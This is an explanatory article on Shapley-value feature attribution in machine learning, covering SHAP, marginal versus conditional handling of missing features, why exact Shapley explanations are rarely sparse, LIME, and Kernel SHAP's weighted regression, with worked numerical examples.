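# Sparse explanations from Shapley values: SHAP, Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP

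## Shapley values as explanations of a single prediction

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model, such as the price of a particular flat. It gives each input, or feature, a number for how far that feature pushed the prediction up or down. A feature can be one column of a table, such as age, or a group of inputs that the explainer treats as a unit, such as a patch of an image.

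Shapley values are one way to compute these numbers. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published them in 1953 as a way to divide the payout of a joint effort among its participants, and since 2010 researchers have used them to divide a prediction among features. Most people encounter them through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington named in 2017.

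Shapley values give every feature a share of the prediction, so the explanations are long. A model with 200 inputs can easily produce a list of 200 numbers, while someone whose loan application was rejected probably wants two or three reasons. SHAP also has a reputation for providing these shorter explanations, but it is not obvious whether it does, or which part of the method is responsible.

The chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* introduces the idea with the example of a 50-square-metre, second-floor flat near a park, where cats are banned. A model predicts a price of €300,000 for this flat, which is €10,000 below the average prediction of €310,000 over all flats. One possible explanation of the difference attributes +€30,000 to the park, +€10,000 to the size, −€50,000 to the cat ban and €0 to the floor, for a total of −€10,000.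 These values describe the gap between this flat and the average one, and Molnar warns against using them to predict how the price would change if the cat ban were lifted.

Shapley values are easy to compute for a linear model, where feature $j$ contributes its weight times the difference between its value and its average, $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$. Most models that need explaining aren't linear, and in those the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

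### Known and missing features

We can get around this by considering what the model would output if only some of the features were known. A coalition is a subset $S$ of the features that we treat as known, while we treat the rest as missing. The term comes from game theory, where the members of a coalition are players. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output for each coalition. When every feature is known, this is the original prediction. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, so four features give 16 and twenty give over a million.

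Few models accept missing features, so the explainer has to fill in values for them, and the choice of values matters. The simplest option is a baseline, a single reference input that supplies the missing values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices, including an input of all zeros, the average input and a blurred copy of the image. The alternative is background data, a set of baselines. The explainer fills in the missing values from each baseline in turn and averages the model's outputs.

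The explanation of a prediction can change with the background data. In an example in *Shapley Values*, a random forest gives a penguin a 0.21 probability of being female, against an average of 0.51. With all the penguins in the data as the background, most of this bird's features lower that probability, though its bill length raises it. With only penguins of its own species, the Adélie, as the background, the low probability is due to its body weight.

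Background data bring one more decision with them. The marginal way of filling in draws the missing features from the background data regardless of the known ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

The conditional way draws them given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

In both formulas, $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the known values, and $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. The two rules agree if the features are independent. Otherwise, they generally give different results, which lead to different Shapley values.

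Suppose a model adds €20,000 to a flat's price for a lift and €10,000 for a balcony, in a town where half the flats have both and the other half have neither. The model prices a flat with both at €15,000 above the average. Marginal filling-in attributes €10,000 of that to the lift and €5,000 to the balcony, in proportion to their weights in the model. Under conditional filling-in, knowing about either feature reveals the other, so each gets €7,500. Marginal filling-in involves pricing flats with a lift but no balcony, which don't exist in this town and which the model never saw in training. Conditional filling-in avoids this, but it needs a good estimate of how the features occur together, and it credits a feature for what it reveals about other features.

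*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values as the Shapley values of the model's conditional expected output given the known features. The paper then simplifies the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, which makes the conditional expectation equal to the marginal one. If the model is also assumed to be linear, the average input can replace the background data as a single baseline. In practice, many values called SHAP values are therefore computed by filling in the unknown features from their marginal distribution, although the definition is conditional.

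### From coalitions to shares

Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, introduces the formula with a shared taxi ride. Alice, Bob and Charlie ride home together for 51 dollars. The amount Alice adds to the fare depends on who is already in the taxi. She adds 15 dollars if it is empty, 3 if only Charlie is in it, and nothing if Bob is in it, because she and Bob live together. The three can get in in six orders. Alice is first in two of them, second after Bob in one, second after Charlie in one, and last in two, when she again adds nothing. Her share is the average over the six orders, $(2 \cdot 15 + 0 + 3 + 2 \cdot 0)/6$, or 5.50 dollars. By the same calculation, Bob's share is 15.50 and Charlie's is 30, and the three shares add up to the fare.

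A feature's Shapley value is this average, with features for passengers and the value function for the fare:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds when it joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $d!$ orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

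For example, suppose a model has four features, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and its output is $10a + 6bc$. The output does not depend on $d$. Every feature is 1 ("present") in the input and 0 in the baseline, so a known feature enters the model as 1 and a missing one as 0.

| Known features (with or without $d$) | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none, $b$ alone, or $c$ alone | 0 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 6 |
| $a$ alone, $a$ and $b$, or $a$ and $c$ | 10 |
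| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 16 |

Feature $a$ adds 10 to any coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is 10. Feature $d$ adds nothing, so its value is 0. Feature $b$ adds 6 if $c$ is already present and nothing otherwise. The coalitions that contain $c$ but not $b$ are $\{c\}$, $\{a,c\}$, $\{c,d\}$ and $\{a,c,d\}$, and the formula gives them weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The weights sum to 1/2 because $c$ comes before $b$ in half of all orders. The value of $b$ is therefore $6 \times 1/2 = 3$, and by the same reasoning $c$ also gets 3, so the explanation for $(a, b, c, d)$ is $(10, 3, 3, 0)$.

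The Shapley values depend on the baseline as much as on the model. If $c$ had also been 1 in the baseline, $b$'s value would have been the full 6.

Averaging over orders is only one way to split a total, and Shapley's reason for preferring it was a theorem. He wrote down properties that a fair division ought to have and proved that a single formula has all of them:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, or minus the average output if there are background data. In the example, 10 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 16.
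- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution, as $b$ and $c$ do.
- Null feature: a feature that changes the value of no coalition gets zero, as $d$ does.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, this means one can explain each tree separately and average the results.

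The example also shows why only one formula can satisfy all four properties. Sarpong and Commey sketch the argument, which splits a value function into pieces that each contribute a fixed amount only when every feature in a certain group is known. Here one piece contributes 10 once $a$ is known, and the other contributes 6 once both $b$ and $c$ are. In the second piece, $a$ and $d$ are null features and must get zero. Symmetry makes $b$ and $c$ equal, and efficiency makes them add up to 6, so each gets 3. By additivity, each feature's total attribution is the sum of its attributions from the two pieces. Every value function can be split in this way, though some pieces may contribute negative amounts, so the four properties determine every attribution.

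Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different set of properties. They call efficiency "local accuracy", and they add "missingness" (a feature that is absent from the input gets zero attribution) and "consistency" (if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution must not fall). Contrary to their claim, these three properties do not imply symmetry or single out the Shapley values. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample with two features, where each alone yields 1 and both together yield 3. A method that removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the drop it causes gives 2 to the first and 1 to the second. This method satisfies all three properties but treats two interchangeable features differently, whereas their Shapley values are 1.5 each. Adding symmetry back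 to the list restores the uniqueness result, though van Batenburg shows that the weights in the 2017 formula also need correcting.

Shapley values satisfy the four properties for any value function. This weakens an objection to conditional filling-in. *Shapley Values* objects that it violates symmetry, but it satisfies symmetry under its own value function and violates it if we measure what features add under the marginal rule.

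### Why people want fewer features

An explanation is sparse if only a few features have a non-zero attribution. The explanation 10, 3, 3, 0 is hardly sparse, because three of the four features have non-zero attributions, and the fourth has zero only because the model does not use it.

Much of the case for sparse explanations comes from research on how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes and call those the explanation. For instance, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a story about a fatal car crash in their experiments. The story is a few paragraphs long, and its causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident.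 People who explain the crash mention only a few.

People also seem to prefer short explanations when they hear them. In an experiment by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall, a woman called Cheryl has gained weight, feels tired and is nauseous. Participants preferred "she is pregnant" to the combination of no exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. They might have chosen the single cause because it was likelier, so Tania Lombrozo tested cases where the combination was more probable and told participants how common each disease was. The preference for the simple explanation shrank, but it didn't go away.

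Unnecessary detail can even mislead people. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked participants to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When some participants also got irrelevant facts about him, their predictions moved towards the middle, as if those facts had diluted the relevant one. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study in which participants learned that the facts had been selected at random. People apparently assume that anyone who tells them something has a reason to. They may make the same mistake when they read a list of 200 attributions, most of them tiny.

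None of this quite justifies keeping only the largest attributions. When people explain an event, they select causes that are unusual or that distinguish it from what they had expected. They attribute the Challenger shuttle explosion to faulty seals and not to the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. Miller notes that machine-learning methods select the features that were important for a decision, and that he knew of no work that selected them the way people do.

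A study of an actual machine-learning system provides evidence for the other side. Todd Kulesza and colleagues showed people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Explanations that were correct but left out causes were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. Kulesza's group concluded that completeness mattered more than correctness, and advised designers to be sound, to be complete and not to overwhelm, which is hard to do all at once. The song study is more relevant than the example of Cheryl's symptoms to the narrow question of what helps a person understand a model, and it supports longer explanations.

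The best explanation also depends on who is asking for it. Another chapter of Molnar's textbook, *Human-friendly Explanations*, recommends giving one to three reasons to lay people and to anyone short of time. Molnar tells readers to ignore this advice if they are debugging a model or are legally required to name every factor, because they need the full attribution.

### LIME's limit on length

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built the preference for short lists into a method. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, they argue, it isn't reasonable to expect any user to understand it, even with every weight on display. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Formally, the explanation of input $x$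 is

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. The loss $L$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ on a set of samples, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to samples close to $x$. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes the complexity of $g$.

To explain how a classifier labels a document, LIME removes words at random, runs the classifier on what remains, and repeats this a few thousand times. Then it fits a linear function of which words are present to the classifier's outputs. The penalty on the function's complexity is zero for up to $K$ words and infinite beyond that, so the explanation can use at most $K$ words. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with a lasso, a linear regression whose penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients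 sets some of them to exactly zero. It then fits an ordinary regression on the chosen words alone.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. These few words were enough to show that the classifier relied on message headers, and weights for the other words in the post would have added little.

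LIME gives up the efficiency property for this brevity. Its weights aren't guaranteed to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so a reader can't tell from the list alone how much of the prediction it accounts for.

### SHAP as the proposed remedy

SHAP is supposed to provide both a short list and a Shapley guarantee.

Shapley values were proposed for explaining machine learning predictions before LIME. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko used them to explain individual classifications in 2010 and improved the computation in 2014, but the idea didn't catch on straight away. Molnar suspects this was partly because estimation was slow and no code had been published. After LIME appeared, Lundberg and Lee (2016) adopted its objective in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* and showed that one particular choice of sample weights,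 with no complexity penalty, makes the fitted model return Shapley values. They called these "expectation Shapley values", or ES values, and named the accompanying code esvalues. They introduced the name SHAP in their longer 2017 paper.

People use "SHAP" to mean the approach, the values it produces, or (in lower case) the Python package that Lundberg wrote, so a claim about what SHAP can do may be true of one of these but not another. Molnar compares the name to Post-it and Frisbee, brand names that have come to stand for a whole category of product.

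In the list of limitations in *Shapley Values*, Molnar writes that the Shapley value "is the wrong explanation method if you seek sparse explanations", because it uses all the features and people prefer selective explanations. He thinks LIME might be the better choice for lay readers. He also suggests SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, and writes that it builds on the Shapley value "but can also provide explanations with few features".

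At face value this is odd, because SHAP values are Shapley values computed for a particular value function. If Shapley values are unsuited to explanations with few features, it's hard to see how choosing a filler for missing features would make them suitable. Molnar seems to agree in his own book on SHAP, where the chapter on limitations has a section titled "SHAP values don't always provide human-friendly explanations". The derivation in Lundberg and Lee's 2016 paper also sets to zero the term that kept LIME's explanations short. If SHAP does produce explanations with few features, the reason is more likely to be the procedure that computes the values than their definition.

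## Why Shapley values rarely leave a feature out

Molnar writes in *Shapley Values* that these explanations "use all the features", which is true in the sense that every feature receives a value. But some values can be zero, and people tend to leave those features off the list. How short an exact Shapley explanation can be therefore depends on when a value is exactly zero.

A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of what it adds to each coalition of the other features, and every weight is positive. The value is zero only if the feature adds nothing to any coalition, which makes it a null feature, or if it raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others by amounts that cancel exactly in the average. With twenty features, a given feature can join 524,288 coalitions, and if it changes the output in only one of them, its value is still nonzero.

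Whether a feature is null depends on both the model and the filler for missing values. With a single baseline, a feature is null if the model ignores it or if the input and the baseline have the same value for it, since swapping them changes nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest using this to explain a rejected loan application. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets zero, and the explanation covers only the things the applicant could change. With background data, this kind of zero is much rarer, because the input would normally have to match every baseline in the set.

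### Linear models

For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is the product given earlier, $w_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, where $w_j$ is the feature's weight. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) prove this in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. When a feature joins a coalition, its actual value replaces its average in the sum, which changes the output by this product. The change is the same for every coalition, so the average over coalitions is also this product.

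Effects can't cancel in a linear model, so a feature's attribution is zero only if its weight is zero or its value is exactly average. A feature that is either 0 or 1 can't equal its average unless it has the same value throughout the data. If a lift adds €20,000 to the price of a flat and half of all flats have one, a flat with a lift gets +€10,000 for it and a flat without one gets −€10,000. A linear model with 200 non-zero weights will therefore usually produce 200 non-zero attributions.

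The formula also means that two features with the same weight and the same value can get different attributions. Suppose a model adds two independent features that are each either 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input. If the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%, their attributions are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two features alike. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think the result is sensible because the attributions explain why the prediction differs from the average prediction, and a feature close to its own average contributes little to that difference.

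### Interactions

Most models also contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, recommend a form of the Shapley value that makes their treatment easy to see:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}, \qquad m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

Here $m(S)$ is the part of the output that the features in $S$ produce only together, after subtracting what smaller groups of them produce. Statisticians call splitting the output this way a functional ANOVA decomposition, and Herren and Hahn (2022) use it to study SHAP in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. The Shapley value divides each $m(S)$ equally among the features in $S$, which is why $b$ and $c$ got 3 each in the earlier example. If a model multiplies ten features that are all 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, each gets a tenth of the result.

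If the baseline has neither faulty seals nor oxygen, Shapley values give the two equal credit for the Challenger explosion, whereas people would blame the seals. Only the seals get credit if the baseline includes oxygen, but then the person who chose the baseline has selected the cause.

The average over coalitions can even assign a nonzero value to a feature that makes no difference in the case being explained. Suppose a bank's model approves any applicant who has either a steady income or a guarantor, and the four possible kinds of applicant are equally common, so three quarters of applicants are approved. For an applicant with an income but no guarantor, "you have a steady income" would be a complete explanation, because the income is enough for approval. Yet the Shapley values are 3/8 for the income and −1/8 for the lack of a guarantor. If we don't know the income, learning that there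 is no guarantor lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, a change of −1/4. If we already know the income, it changes nothing. The average of −1/4 and 0 is −1/8.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) treats cases like this as errors. It counts a feature as relevant only if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and it proves that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values while relevant ones have zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) includes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. Calling these values wrong goes too far, since Shapley values measure how the expected output changes as features become known, and the missing guarantor does change it. But the criticism has some force for someone who wants a short explanation, because a set of features that guarantees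 the prediction can be much smaller than the set with non-zero Shapley values.

### Zero does not mean unused

Suppose there are two features, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 2$, $v(\{2\}) = 3$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. Feature 1 adds 2 when it comes first and subtracts 2 when it comes second, lowering the output from 3 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average, zero, even though it changes the output by 2 in either order. Feature 2 adds 3 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. An explanation that lists only feature 2 looks complete because that value equals the whole prediction, but it omits feature 1's effect.

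In most real models, a feature's contributions cancel exactly only by coincidence, so its Shapley value is more likely to be near zero than exactly zero. Enouen and Liu suggest checking SHAP values by training a model without interactions on the same data. If this simpler model is just as accurate, they think the SHAP values are generally trustworthy. If it isn't, the original model probably relies on interactions that a single number per feature can't show.

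*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature isn't necessarily safe to discard even if its SHAP value is zero for every row of the data. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. This might seem safer than relying on a single prediction, since a feature that matters should get a non-zero value somewhere.

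We can see the problem in the town where half the flats have both a lift and a balcony and the other half have neither. Suppose a model prices these combinations as follows, relative to a flat with neither:

| Flat | Price difference |
|---|---|
| neither | €0 |
| balcony only | +€5,000 |
| lift only | −€5,000 |
| both | +€10,000 |

The model's average price over the town's flats is €5,000. For a flat with both a lift and a balcony, we start from this average and fill in missing features marginally. If we learn about the lift first, the expected price is the average of "lift only" and "both", or €2,500, so the lift lowers it by €2,500. If we learn about the balcony first, the expected price is €7,500, and the lift then raises it by €2,500 to €10,000. The lift's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero. It is also zero for flats with neither feature, and so for every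 flat in town, even though the lift always affects the model's price. The cancellation relies on the model's prices for flats with only a lift or only a balcony, and the town has no such flats.

In this town we could drop the lift anyway, because we can tell from the balcony whether there is a lift. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a harder case, where the data lie on a ring and the output varies with a feature that the other feature can't replace. That feature still has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring. To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, which creates the missing combinations. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination that can arise this way, the model doesn't depend on that feature.

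### Unused does not mean zero

The reverse can also happen. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second feature. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. If both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the features.

| Known features | $v(S)$, marginal | $v(S)$, conditional |
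|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal filling-in, $x_2$ adds nothing to any coalition, and $x_1$ gets the full 1/2. Under conditional filling-in, knowing $x_2$ changes the expected output as much as knowing $x_1$ does. Whichever comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4. The null-feature property still holds, because $x_2$ changes the value of a coalition even though it doesn't change the model's output.

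Any dependence between features can have this effect, not just an exact copy. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. When explaining the model, they added body mass index (BMI), which it doesn't use, to the list of features. BMI's marginal values were zero, but its conditional values weren't, because BMI is correlated with features the model does use. Adding BMI also reduced the conditional importance of the other features.

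This also explains a puzzling result in Sundararajan and Najmi's paper, where conditional values seem to break additivity. For one input, feature $y$ gets 22.5 in the model $y^2$ and nothing in the model $x$, but 13.25 in their sum, $x + y^2$. They computed the first two numbers with a single feature on the list and the third with both. With both features on the list throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 in $y^2$ and 2 in $x$, which add up to 13.25.

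Naive estimates of conditional Shapley values can be as far from sparse as possible. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose every value is unique in the data, which is common for precise measurements. Any one feature then identifies the row and hence the prediction, so the first feature added gets the entire difference from the average prediction and the rest get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same share, including features the model ignores. A practical estimator has to pool similar rows to avoid this, and the attributions in Sundararajan and Najmi's tests changed with how similar the rows had to be.

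### Marginal or conditional?

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal filling-in was the right choice. A model's inputs cause its output in the sense that changing an input may change the output, however the features affect one another in the world. To find the effect of an input, we should set it by hand and leave the others as they were. We learn nothing about the others from a value we set ourselves, so the expected output is the marginal one. On this view, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values incorrectly but approximated them with the correct quantity, so approximating their definition more closely makes the explanations worse.

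Aas and colleagues set out to make that improvement. They take the conditional definition as correct because the conditional expectation estimates the prediction from the known features with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that the marginal shortcut "may give very wrong explanations" because features in real data are rarely independent. In their mortgage example, with 28 features in 12 groups, one group raised a customer's predicted probability of default the most under conditional filling-in and lowered it the most under marginal filling-in.

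Sundararajan and Najmi argue against conditional values, mainly because a feature that the model ignores should get zero. If a lender has to show that its model doesn't use a protected characteristic, a non-zero attribution would wrongly suggest that it does. Aas and colleagues share this intuition, writing that a non-zero value for a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd", although their preferred values allow this in the copied-feature example.

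Both camps ran experiments on linear models with correlated features, and each found its own approach more accurate. In simulations by Aas and colleagues, conditional estimates were more accurate than marginal ones once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues got smaller errors from marginal filling-in. The results conflict because the groups measured error against different targets. Aas and colleagues used the exact conditional values as the truth, while Janzing and colleagues used $w_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, which is the marginal value. The experiments measure estimation error, so they can't settle which quantity to estimate.

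Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, think the answer depends on the purpose. In a test with loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one at a time, to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear on the scale they used, and a feature's marginal value is the change from setting it to its average.

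Their second test favours conditional values. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and trained a lasso to predict it. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40. A lasso tends to give weight to only one gene from a correlated group, and it may be the wrong one. A biologist deciding which genes to test next would want the whole group on the list, even if the model uses only one of them.

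*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, that the right filler depends on why the features are correlated. The causal values equal the marginal ones if the features merely share a common cause, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other. This requires knowing the causes, which people often don't.

Researchers haven't settled on marginal or conditional values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say marginal filling-in is more widely used in practice because the conditional distribution is hard to sample from, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values "standard". The case for marginal values seems stronger when the goal is to explain what a model did with an input, and Chen and colleagues agree that most applications have this goal. Of the two, only marginal values reliably give zero to unused features.

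### The missingness property

Lundberg and Lee's missingness property sounds as if it would produce zeros, since it gives no attribution to a feature that is missing from the input:

$$x'_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0$$

The symbol $x'_i$ is 1 if the feature is present in the input and 0 if it is missing, regardless of whether the feature's own value is zero. A flat without a balcony has a 0 in the balcony column, but $x'_i$ is 1 because we know that the flat has no balcony, so the feature can get an attribution like any other. When every column of a table has a value, every $x'_i$ is 1 and missingness has no effect.

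Lundberg and Lee need missingness for a technical reason. Their explanation adds up the products $\phi_i x'_i$. If the switch $x'_i$ is 0, the product is 0 whatever $\phi_i$ is, so we could give a missing feature an attribution of a million without changing the total. Missingness rules this out by requiring $\phi_i$ to be 0, which lets them apply the Shapley uniqueness proofs to this class of explanations. LIME and the other methods they compare with SHAP already satisfy it. Missingness applies only to features that were never part of the input, so it can't remove any other feature from the explanation.

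### Models that use few features

Exact Shapley values are sparse when the model is, provided that missing features are filled in from a baseline or the marginal distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a lasso to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on each of 442 patients. The model kept three measurements: BMI, blood pressure and one of the blood serum measurements. With a baseline as the filler, the other seven get exactly zero for every patient, without a selection step. Conditional values for the same model were non-zero for the unused measurements too. A decision tree that uses 3 of 100 features likewise has at most three non-zero attributions under marginal filling-in. In a large ensemble or neural network that uses nearly all of its inputs, few features are guaranteed a zero.

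## Kernel SHAP: Shapley values by weighted regression

The exact Shapley formula needs the model's output for every coalition, and twenty features already have over a million. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their 2017 paper, estimates the values from a few thousand. Like LIME, it fits a linear function to the model's outputs with different features missing. To explain one prediction:

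1. Draw a coalition, for example one where age and income are known and everything else is missing.
2. Fill in the missing features from the background data and average the model's outputs to get $v(S)$.
3. Give the coalition a weight that depends only on how many features it contains.
4. After a few thousand coalitions, fit a weighted linear regression. Each coalition is one row of the regression's data, with a 1 for each known feature, a 0 for each missing one, and $v(S)$ as the number to predict. The coefficients are the attributions.

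Kernel SHAP only needs a model that the user can submit inputs to and read outputs from, so it can explain a random forest, a neural network or a credit score that a company sells over the internet. The regression doesn't depend on how the missing values were filled in, so it works equally well with conditional values.

Kernel SHAP's drawback is that it needs many model runs. For a model with $M$ features, the shap package evaluates $v(S)$ for $2M + 2048$ coalitions by default, and each evaluation takes one model run per background row. With 20 features and 100 background rows, a single explanation takes 2,088 evaluations, or 208,800 model runs. DeepSHAP is much faster, but it only works on neural networks.

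### The Shapley kernel

LIME's choices of loss, sample weights and complexity penalty are heuristic, and the coefficients they produce generally aren't Shapley values. Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper gives the choices that do produce them:

$$\Omega(g) = 0, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}, \qquad L = \sum_{S} \pi(S)\,\bigl[v(S) - g(S)\bigr]^2$$

Here the linear function $g(S)$ adds the attributions of the features in $S$ to an intercept $\phi_0$. The weights $\pi(S)$ are called the Shapley kernel. Setting $\Omega(g) = 0$ removes the penalty that keeps LIME's explanations short, so Kernel SHAP's explanations need not be short. If we restore a penalty, the regression generally stops returning Shapley values.

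The formula for $\pi(S)$ divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, and Lundberg and Lee treat these two weights as infinite. The regression must therefore fit both coalitions exactly, so the intercept equals $v(\varnothing)$, the average output, and the attributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. This is the efficiency property, and it holds no matter how few other coalitions we query. Software can avoid the infinities by fixing the intercept in advance and giving the last feature whatever remains of the total. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, mention the cruder option of using a very large weight, such as a million.

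The kernel looks arbitrary, but a short proof by Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, shows where it comes from. If we solve the regression over all coalitions, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}{M} + \sum_{0<|S|<M} \frac{\pi(S)}{M-1}\,\bigl(M \cdot 1_{i \in S} - |S|\bigr)\,v(S)$$

where $1_{i \in S}$ is 1 if $S$ contains $i$ and 0 otherwise. Coalitions with $i$ count positively and coalitions without it count negatively. Multiplying out the factors in front of $v(S)$ gives $(|S|-1)!\,(M-|S|)!/M!$ for a coalition with $i$, and $-|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!/M!$ for one without. These are the same weights that $v(S)$ has in the Shapley formula, where it appears either just after $i$ joins or just before.

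This is also why regression uses queries efficiently. Every $v(S)$ contributes to the attribution of every feature, whereas each query would help estimate at most two Shapley values if we sampled the Shapley formula directly.

Abraham Charnes and three colleagues published an equivalent result before SHAP, in a 1988 volume on econometrics. They obtained the Shapley value by solving a constrained least-squares problem. Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that they discovered the parallel while preparing their paper, and later papers on Kernel SHAP credit both groups.

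### The four-feature example

We can check the theorem on the earlier model $10a + 6bc$, which has four features and ignores $d$. With $M = 4$, the kernel gives a weight of 1/4 to coalitions of one feature, 1/8 to coalitions of two and 1/4 to coalitions of three. There are 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones:

| Coalitions | Weight of each | $v(S)$ | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | 1/4 | 10 | 10 |
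| $\{b\}$, $\{c\}$ | 1/4 | 0 | 3 |
| $\{d\}$ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$ | 1/8 | 10 | 13 |
| $\{a,d\}$ | 1/8 | 10 | 10 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | 1/8 | 6 | 6 |
| $\{b,d\}$, $\{c,d\}$ | 1/8 | 0 | 3 |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | 1/4 | 16 | 16 |
| $\{a,b,d\}$, $\{a,c,d\}$ | 1/4 | 10 | 13 |
| $\{b,c,d\}$ | 1/4 | 6 | 6 |

The regression returns $(10, 3, 3, 0)$, the same Shapley values as before. The last column shows what these attributions predict for each coalition. For feature $a$, the first term of the formula above is 16/4 = 4. Coalitions of one feature add 2.5, coalitions of two add 2 and coalitions of three add 1.5, for a total of 10.

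The fit is off by 3 whenever exactly one of $b$ and $c$ is known, because a linear function can't express that the two only matter together. The weighted sum of the squared errors is 13.5, the lowest possible for attributions that sum to 16.

The shorter explanation $(10, 6, 0, 0)$ also sums to 16, but its weighted squared error is 27, twice as high. A penalty on the number of features could offset that difference, but the theorem sets the penalty to zero, so the regression splits the 6 between $b$ and $c$.

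### Which coalitions to query

With four features, we can query every coalition. The shap package does this by default for up to 11 features. Eleven features have 2,046 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, which is within the default limit of 2,070 queries. With 20 features, the default covers only about 0.2% of the coalitions, so the choice of coalitions matters.

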